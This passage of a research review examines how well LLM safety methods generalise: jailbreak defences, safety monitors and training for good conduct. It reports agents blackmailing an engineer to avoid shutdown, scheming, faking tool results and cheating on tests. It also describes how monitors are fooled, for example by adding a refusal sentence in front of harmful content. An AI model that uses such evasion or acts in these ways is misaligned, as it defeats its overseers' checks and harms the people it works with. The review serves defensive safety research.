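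The defender's refusals rose by 38.5 points on AutoDAN, but by only 3.5 on PAIR and not at all on translated requests, so it hasn't simply started refusing more of everything. It can also still separate many harmful prompts from harmless ones, since it refused 99% of XSTest's harmful prompts. It probably learned to refuse certain framings that many attacks share, such as fiction and role-play. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that it classifies prompts by their framing instead of the user's intent. They consider this a reasonable tradeoff because most real jailbreaks involve some kind of pretending, but it would make the model a poor assistant for novelists.

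Another useful test would be to have the attacker rewrite harmless requests in the same style. If the defender refused those as often as the harmful rewrites, its apparent robustness would come almost entirely from recognizing the style.

### Consistency training

A model that refuses a plain request already has a good answer to the same request in disguise. Consistency training uses that answer as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions:

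- **Output consistency.** The model answers the plain request, and fine-tuning teaches it to give the same answer to the disguised one.
- **Activation consistency.** Training pulls the activations on the disguised request towards those on the plain one, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

The team used between 830 and 1,330 examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table shows results for output consistency. Safe rates are from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that the team combined with jailbreaks. The last two columns show refusals of harmless prompts.

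| Model | Safe rate | XSTest refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, before | 28.7% | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, after | 96.5% | 27.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 32.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, after | 97.1% | 22.1% | 26.9% |

Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose, so over-refusal can't explain much of its gain. Over-refusal may explain more of Gemini's gain. With activation consistency, Gemini refused only 4.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but its safe rate was just 47.8%.

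Neither set of results isolates out-of-distribution robustness, because the test mixed jailbreaks used in training with new ones, and Irpan and colleagues don't report the two separately. Most of the improvement could be on the jailbreaks used in training.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change how the model learns. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the plain request and scores each token yₜ of that answer:

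δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

Here δₜ is a penalty that is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher considers improbable, such as the first word of a harmful answer. "On-policy" means that the student is trained on answers it currently generates, while ordinary consistency training has it imitate answers collected beforehand.

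In the main jailbreak test, the on-policy method cut attack success on three models from 32–38% to at most 1%. But the team trained on PAIR-style disguises of 100 harmful requests and tested on PAIR-style disguises of 100 others, so this is an in-distribution test. It shows that the models didn't just memorize the training prompts, but it doesn't measure robustness to attacks that use a cipher or an unfamiliar language.

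A second test trained a separate attacker against each model. It succeeded on the following shares of 83 harmful requests:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary consistency training | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained versions of Qwen3-4B had resisted every attack in the first test, so the gap of almost 17 points suggests a difference in robustness that the in-distribution score did not show. However, the attacker started from PAIR examples, so the attack was mostly a stronger search among familiar disguises. Some models also became less capable. Ordinary consistency training lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model with that much damage might resist attacks because it can no longer give a useful answer. With on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b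 still scored 88.4%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2%.

Han and colleagues ran one experiment with a clearer distribution shift. They trained models to mention relevant safety facts in four areas, including medicine and chemicals, and tested them on prompts about animals, children and the outdoors. On-policy training did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two models and about equally well on the third. This is evidence of OOD improvement, but not of effective robustness without scores on new prompts from the training areas.

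### Larger models and more training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how size and adversarial training affect the robustness of models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and genuine email. One model family ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. Each round of adversarial training added 200 examples with a new GCG suffix fitted to the current model. Attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

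The team then changed the attack. These are the results for models trained against GCG suffixes:

| New attack | Did the robustness transfer? |
|---|---|
| BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a suffix | Yes, at every size |
| GCG text inserted 90% of the way through the prompt | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG text at the start of the prompt | Not reliably at any size |

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, robustness to BEAST rose in proportion to robustness to GCG, and model size gave no extra advantage, as would be expected if the models followed a shared trend. Larger models did have an advantage when the researchers moved the adversarial text slightly. This could be effective robustness, but they didn't fit a baseline. Moving this text to the start of the prompt defeated models of every size, though the researchers ran that compute-intensive test with only one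 random seed.

More adversarial training helps against attacks close to those in training, and this protection extends a little further in larger models. Training on random suffixes, a weak attack, lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less.

These models are classifiers, and a model that writes answers may behave differently. In the CHASE experiments, further rounds did improve transfer. The average harm score on the five held-out attacks fell from 0.27 after one round to 0.16 after two and 0.12 after three. But Markasserithodi and colleagues measured refusals of harmless fiction only after the first round, so the later gains could have come with even more over-refusal.

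### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence often lower its reported scores. This fits the theory of the linear trend, which requires the shift to be independent of the model. For example, when the CHASE team tested its defender on PAIR prompts reused from a public collection, none succeeded. But the defender refused only 13% of prompts when the team ran PAIR afresh, which let PAIR revise each prompt after seeing the defender's replies. The two tests used different scoring rules, but these alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

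Retraining the CHASE attacker against the improved defender also raised its success rate, from 51% to 62%. The answers it obtained were less useful, though, with the average harm score falling from 0.47 to 0.24. A study of effective robustness should report fixed and adapted attacks separately, because a model can be well above the baseline on one and no better than ordinary models on the other.

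## Fine-tuned monitors

A monitor leaves the model as it is and only has to recognise when a conversation has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues argue that this often seems much easier than fixing the model. But a monitor also learns from examples, so it can miss kinds of failure that weren't in its training data.

### Training a monitor

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score. They then fine-tune it on labelled conversations. If y is 1 for an unsafe conversation and 0 for a safe one, and p is the monitor's probability that the conversation is unsafe, training lowers the loss

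L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

The developer then sets the threshold so that only a small share of safe ID conversations, such as 1%, score above it. Because so few conversations score above the threshold, a few odd ones can move it. Neither step uses unfamiliar conversations.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues call their benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. Its training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from the public dataset HH-RLHF. A language model wrote answers with different levels of harmful intent, and a judge model scored how harmful each answer really was. The team used those scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe.

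They kept seven kinds of failure out of this training set and built a test for each. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for a monitor based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | What the assistant does | Conversations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Gives harmful answers like those in training | 784 | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Steers users into harming their own interests | 1,499 | 82.7% |
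| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users instead of being truthful | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | 583 | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and tries to hide it | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to email out user data | 1,488 | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or impossible action worked | 1,458 | 0.6% |
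| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.0% |

The paper gives the monitor's average recall as 38.8%, but this figure includes the in-distribution test. The average over the seven out-of-distribution tests is 31.3%.

Recall was much higher when only the answer was unfamiliar. It averaged 57% on the controlling, sycophancy and scheming tests, which take their prompts from the same source as the training data, and 12% on the other four tests, which have unfamiliar prompts.

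To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues gave a judge model a description of each failure and asked it which conversations matched. In six of the seven OOD tests, at least 98% of the conversations matched their description, compared with 92.8% in the controlling test. In the monitor's training data, 7.8% of the sampled conversations matched the description of controlling, and at most 2.9% matched any other description. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to judge errors. Even so, controlling is the least clearly OOD of the seven tests, which may help explain its high recall.

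### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A monitor estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. An OOD detector estimates how much it differs from the training data, and Feng and colleagues tested whether adding one would catch failures that the monitor missed. Their two most successful detectors work as follows:

- **Perplexity.** The team fine-tuned a language model to predict the text of safe training conversations. A conversation gets a high score if its tokens surprise this model on average.
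- **Mahalanobis distance.** This detector uses the monitor's own activations at the last token, h. With μ as the mean and Σ as the covariance of these activations over safe training conversations, the distance is √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)). A deviation counts for more in directions where safe conversations vary little.

The combined score for a conversation x is

S(x) = S_monitor(x) + λ · S_detector(x)

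The team chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on the ID test. They used no OOD data to set it.

With both detectors, the 9B monitor's ID recall rose from 90.8% to 91.1%, a difference of about two conversations. Its average OOD recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. (The paper's averages, which include the ID test, rise from 38.8% to 45.7%.) Recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming, but stayed below 3% on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception.

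Perplexity works best when much of the text is unusual, as in a gushing compliment. When an assistant lies about a tool call, only a few tokens are unusual, so averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

The team also trained five monitors and used the highest of their scores, expecting the monitors to disagree about unfamiliar conversations. But the five gave very similar scores, and average OOD recall was slightly lower than with one monitor.

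### A baseline from six monitors

The team trained monitors on six base models, all with the same data, so their scores without detectors are enough for a rough baseline. On logit axes, the best straight line through the six is

logit(OOD recall) = 0.78 × logit(ID recall) − 2.63

with an R² of 0.88. The table shows how far each monitor falls from this line, with and without the two detectors. OOD recall is the average over the seven tests.

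| Base model | ID, alone | OOD, alone | ρ, alone | ID, with detectors | OOD, with detectors | ρ, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 21.4% | −2.2 | 86.7% | 27.4% | +3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 31.3% | +1.4 | 91.1% | 39.2% | +8.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 32.9% | −1.1 | 92.6% | 33.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 21.5% | +0.8 | 84.2% | 29.9% | +8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 24.0% | −1.1 | 88.5% | 31.7% | +5.7 |
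| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 28.5% | +2.3 | 88.8% | 37.0% | +10.5 |

The line predicts that the 9B monitor's small ID gain would raise its OOD recall by about 0.6 points, but recall rose by 7.9. The detectors therefore added effective robustness, as they did for five of the six base models. In each of those five, they added more than the distance between the line and any monitor without detectors. But the gain depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detectors raised the paper's average for the 9B monitor by only 1.8 points.

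Larger monitors without detectors had higher recall on both ID and OOD tests but stayed close to the trend line, so scale added little or no effective robustness. The 1.5B Qwen monitor with detectors had slightly higher OOD recall than the 32B one without them, despite a lower ID score.

The exception is Gemma 2 27B, which gained almost nothing from the detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly, because they used the same training settings for every model size.

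The baseline has only six monitors, and the average hides differences between the tests. No monitor without detectors caught any insecure code, so that test has no trend. On scheming, the smallest Qwen monitor caught 35.8%, more than either larger Qwen monitor.

### False alarms on harmless input

Every conversation in the seven OOD tests is unsafe, so a detector that flags anything unfamiliar will raise recall on them. MOOD checks for this with 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The 9B monitor flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with the perplexity detector, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector, and 97.8% with both. Using both detectors would therefore be impractical for a model offered in Swahili.

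The detectors still gain effective robustness, but the gain is less valuable because they miss fewer failures partly by raising more false alarms. The threshold hides this increase because it limits false alarms only on familiar conversations.

The remedy can require little data. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering its average recall on the unsafe tests. However, a developer would have to notice each new kind of harmless input and repeat the fix. MOOD also has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test whether the 20 examples made the detector more likely to miss harm in that language.

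### More varied training data

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the variety of its web images, and more varied failures might help monitors in the same way. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the OOD tests to the training data. For each kind of failure, they trained six monitors, each on one of the other six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. They compared these with a single monitor trained on all six kinds together. If the single monitor does better, variety has helped more than similarity between particular kinds of failure can explain.

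| Failure left out of training | Original 9B monitor | Any of six monitors | One monitor trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

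Varied data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but elsewhere it made little difference or did slightly worse. The comparison slightly favors the group, because six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. The results also changed with the base model. With Qwen2.5 32B, the single monitor caught 7.3% of the missing-tool cases, compared with 27.8% for the group. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

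Still, the single monitors' average recall rose from the original 31.3% to 51.8%, a larger improvement than the detectors achieved. Some of this improvement comes from overlap, since training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. We can't calculate these monitors' effective robustness without their in-distribution scores.

Developers can also vary the format of the training data. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small released monitor, on 1,000 safety cases, each presented as a prompt, an answer, a longer conversation, and a record of one or several AI agents at work. Besides the usual loss, they used one that makes the monitor's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats, and another that penalises misplaced confidence.

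On familiar prompt and response tests, average F1 fell by only 0.35 points. On three tests with unfamiliar agent records or safety rules, it rose from 23.6 to 68.7. Fine-tuning on the same data without the two extra losses reached 55.7, so most of the gain came from the data.

This looks like a very large gain in effective robustness, because scores on the familiar tests barely changed. However, the training data included synthetic agent records, so the agent test was only partly unfamiliar. As on R-Judge, a monitor can also get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. If half the cases are unsafe, flagging every case would give an F1 of 66.7, about the same as the new monitor's 66.4 on the agent test. The monitor's false positive rate would show whether it is overflagging.

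### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Many monitor tests are less demanding than MOOD because their test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this overstates performance on new data, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in outside content, and harmless text. The study tested linear probes on a language model's activations, which are simpler classifiers than fine-tuned monitors.

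Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the resulting AUC with the AUC from an ordinary split, where every dataset appears in both training and testing.

| Language model | Ordinary split | Dataset left out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
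| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The ordinary scores are also a poor guide to which probe will do best on a new dataset. Llama's probe has the lowest ordinary score of the four but the second-highest score on left-out data. Part of the drop in AUC on left-out data may be an artefact, because that AUC pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

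False alarms also rose. The Llama probe wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17% when it had not. Unlike the Swahili false alarms, these came from a classifier with no OOD detector.

One likely reason for the drop is that 11 of the datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label those prompts correctly by identifying the dataset instead of detecting malice. Another classifier identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time from the same activations.

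Fomin also looked for features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r = min over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in one Llama classifier, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Removing those 14 barely changed the AUC because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the drop. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from, changed overall performance on left-out data by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

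### Ten released monitors

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released monitors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The top scorer, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the monitor may have been trained on the public prompts.

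The subtraction compares scores on different mixtures of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A monitor that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so its score will fall on the new set even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both sets.

Young's published totals allow a rough correction:

| Monitor | Stated gap (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
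|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |

After the correction, Qwen3Guard's gap is still between 53 and 62 points, while LlamaGuard's almost disappears. The ranges allow for any number of correct answers on the 10 harmless new prompts.

Even the corrected gap is an imperfect measure of generalization, because some of the labels are debatable. In one new prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Most prompts in that category are labeled for blocking, but there is little reason for a monitor trained to catch dangerous content to flag this request.

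These scores don't provide a usable baseline either. For the nine monitors with published scores on both sets, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.10. The MOOD monitors were trained on the same data, and their scores fell fairly close to a line. Young's monitors come from different companies that used different training data, some of which may include the public prompts.

Young recommends judging monitors by how little their accuracy drops, which favours Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, with a gap of 6.5 points. But this monitor was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts, so its accuracy had less room to drop. It also handled only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly.

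### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

Some monitors learn a shortcut that their ordinary test scores don't reveal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from MOOD's, examined WildGuardMix, a popular dataset for training monitors. The dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A monitor trained on it can therefore learn that any answer containing a refusal is safe.

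The team added a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful answers, leaving the harmful content intact. They tried three refusals and, as a control, three other sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows the share of all harmful answers that a monitor originally caught but missed after at least one of the three additions.

| Monitor | Training data | Refusal added | Control added |
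|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 and added reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught only 67.4% of these answers, so adding refusals made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. In GR-Train, fewer than 1% of refusals are labeled "harmful". The added refusals barely affected monitors trained on Aegis 2.0, which includes 5,200 extra safe answers that explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject. The monitors differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the idea that varied safe answers weaken the shortcut.

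Smaller monitors were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. The team also found a way to repair monitors without retraining the full model, by suppressing a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut. Before the repair, an average of 16.4% of all harmful answers across seven monitors were caught at first but missed once the team added a refusal. The repair reduced this to 3.4%, while performance on unaltered answers stayed about the same. The team developed the repair using only refusals at the start of an answer, but it also worked on refusals in other positions and on another dataset. This is a promising case of effective robustness, though only against this one shortcut.

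### Monitors that reason first

Some monitors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) train such monitors by having a stronger model write the reasoning for existing safety examples, filtering it for quality, and fine-tuning a small model on the result. They then train the small model further on difficult examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

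*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) allows two close comparisons between monitors with and without reasoning. Among monitors trained on Aegis 2.0, the one with reasoning had an F1 of 85.7 on that dataset and 83.4 on WildGuardMix, while the one without had 86.8 and 82.1. A reasoning monitor trained on WildGuardMix had 88.2 on that dataset and 83.8 on Aegis 2.0, compared with 88.9 and 81.9 for WildGuard. In both cases, the reasoning monitor was slightly worse on familiar data and slightly better on unfamiliar data. This hints at effective robustness of a point or two, but WildGuard also has a different base model.

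Islam and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with their own monitor, ARBITER. It writes the strongest cases that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe, compares them, and gives a verdict. They averaged its training loss separately over the reasoning, the verdict and the rest of the output, so that the long reasoning wouldn't outweigh the few tokens of the verdict. The table shows the change in F1 relative to a monitor with the same base model and dataset, but without reasoning and with an ordinary loss.

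| Training data | Same dataset (ID) | Other datasets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | +3.2 | WildGuardMix +1.6, ToxicChat +0.3 |
| WildGuardMix | +0.9 | Aegis 2.0 +0.2, ToxicChat −3.2 |
| ToxicChat | +0.9 | Aegis 2.0 +6.3, WildGuardMix +3.7 |

The average gain was 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.5 on unfamiliar data, so there is no general sign of effective robustness. Training on ToxicChat gave much better transfer, but this may be due to the new loss rather than the reasoning. With the ordinary loss, simple reasoning lowered F1 in all nine combinations of training and test data, and the experiment did not test the new loss without reasoning.

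Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, also found no benefit from reasoning on standard benchmarks. With the same base model and data, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Sampling a monitor's reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the verdict for only 5% of inputs, which suggests that the answer was usually determined before the reasoning began.

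Reasoning can also make it harder to set a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful cases and a reasoning monitor caught 10.1%, although their average F1 scores were almost equal. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning monitor giving nearly all its verdicts with extreme confidence, so that its scores hardly separate clear cases from doubtful ones. The two monitors also differ in design and size, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

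## Training for good conduct beyond refusals

An AI agent can do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025, Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which an agent reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds compromising information about the engineer. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Refusal training offers little protection because the agent has no harmful request to decline. Developers have therefore begun to train for good conduct in general, such as honesty and respect for human oversight, and to test the models in settings unlike the training data.

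### Teaching the reasons

Safety training that makes a model behave well in chats doesn't guarantee that it will behave well with tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar case, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

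The Anthropic team tried to close the gap by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. Their main test measured how often the model took a misaligned action in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage, or framing someone for a crime.

| Training data added | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
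| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first attempt, every training transcript showed the assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, but the rate of misaligned actions fell only to 15%. The team then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant still resisted the temptation but more often gave ethical reasons, and training on them worked far better.

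In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much freedom to give automated defences that could cut off customers. Claude declines to name a threshold and discusses how to respond faster while keeping human approval for serious decisions. Training on three million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

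The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added training.

A small outside experiment also supports training on reasons. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training answer began with a sentence stating that it always boxes its final answer. But when a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes was used instead, the model still boxed 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Some of the benefit of adding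 reasons may therefore come from something other than their content.

Varying the format also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning without changing the users' requests. The tools were useless for these requests, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the misalignment scenarios.

### Equal scores on one test

One model was trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios and another on 3 million tokens of advice. They scored about the same on the main test, although it resembled only one model's training data. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct.

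| Model trained on | Misalignment scenarios | New advice requests | Wider assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like scenarios | Close to ID | OOD | OOD |
| Advice to users | OOD | ID | OOD |

The advice-trained model did better on the wider assessment. With the misalignment scenarios as the ID test, the two models have equal ID scores, so the advice-trained model has higher effective robustness. But this comparison has the same problem as the one between companies P and Q, where each model looked robust when the ID test came from the other's data. The advice-trained model would probably also score higher on new advice requests. A baseline that used both ID tests would then predict a higher OOD score for it, which might explain its advantage.

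The comparison therefore can't show that advice is the more robust method after accounting for the difference in data. It does help a developer interpret a 1% rate of misaligned actions, which is a better sign of good conduct elsewhere if the model hasn't been trained on similar scenarios.

Two released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Opus 4.5 was not trained on these scenarios, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

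### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward good conduct directly. They chose 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then used a language model to write realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots just to make their lights brighter for a VIP visit. A good response proposes the least risky option that would work.

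The team trained two models with the same amount of compute. One used only OpenAI's standard data, while the other used trait conversations for 5% of its training. On new trait conversations, which served as the in-distribution test, the standard model scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. The table compares them on out-of-distribution tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other conduct. Its third row is derived from the first two.

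| OOD tests | Tests improved | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44 of 53 | +9.1 |
| Tests built from real user conversations | 14 of 16 | +3.6 |
| All other tests | 30 of 37 | about +11.5 |

After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

Many of the tests share topics with the training conversations, so the team also trained a model for which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects, and its average lead across all 19 was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

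The gains came from the rewards rather than the conversations. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the trait rewards, but none did when the team kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

The trait-trained model also refused more often than the standard model. It declined 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday prompts, compared with 1.5%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the trait-trained model did better in 19 of 20 tests, so refusals can't explain all the improvement.

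### A positive τ and an unknown ρ

The trait-trained model has a positive τ on average relative to the standard model. But its ρ is unknown, because calculating it requires the OOD scores of ordinary models with a trait score of 0.607.

Even a fairly flat baseline could account for the whole average gain. Suppose the standard model scores 50% on some OOD test and ordinary models follow a logit line with a slope of 0.45. The rise in trait score from 0.406 to 0.607 would then predict an OOD score of 59.1%. None of that 9.1-point gain would be effective robustness, whereas all of it would be if the line were horizontal. The line fitted earlier to the change of tool name in PropensityBench had a slope of 0.52, so 0.45 is not an extreme assumption.

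The correlation between trait scores and other scores varies greatly by test. Across 13 OpenAI models, the trait score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour, but an average of only 0.25 across the alignment tests. A higher trait score might therefore predict much of the gain on DeceptionBench. On many other tests, ordinary models' scores are probably too scattered to provide a useful baseline.

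Capability is another possible explanation. The trait-trained model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the standard model, and 30.5% on a software engineering test compared with 23.4%. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that trait training does not harm capability. The higher scores also mean that a baseline for the conduct tests should account for capability.

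One of their other experiments comes closer to showing effective robustness. On five health and mental-health tests, the standard model averaged 0.395 and the trait-trained model 0.455. When both were prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the standard model fell to 0.144 and the trait-trained model to about 0.336, so the gap grew from 6 points to 19. A logit line through both models would have a slope of about 4.5, much steeper than the lines fitted to safety scores so far, so the better starting score probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, which suggests that trait training didn't simply make the model ignore such prompts.

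The team also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A trait-trained model lost much less of its good conduct on other subjects than its comparison model did. But the comparison model had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning, so standard reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

### Midtraining on documents about good conduct

Midtraining takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model is trained on documents such as articles, stories and textbook chapters, which can describe good conduct in far more situations than developers could demonstrate in conversations. Developers hope the model will learn how AI systems are supposed to behave and apply this in situations that its later training doesn't cover.

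OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a fictional scenario, and another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one. The third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

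The effect faded with distance from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions used to create the documents.** The version with aligned documents did best and the version with misaligned documents did worst.
- **Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook.** The order was the same, but the differences were smaller.
- **Chat tests.** The aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results on most tests, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no documents.
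- **Tests of agents.** The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

If ordinary models' OOD scores rise with their ID scores, higher ID scores with no OOD improvement would put the version with aligned documents below that trend. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document about AI misconduct may make the issue more prominent to the model, which could explain why even misaligned documents sometimes helped in chats.

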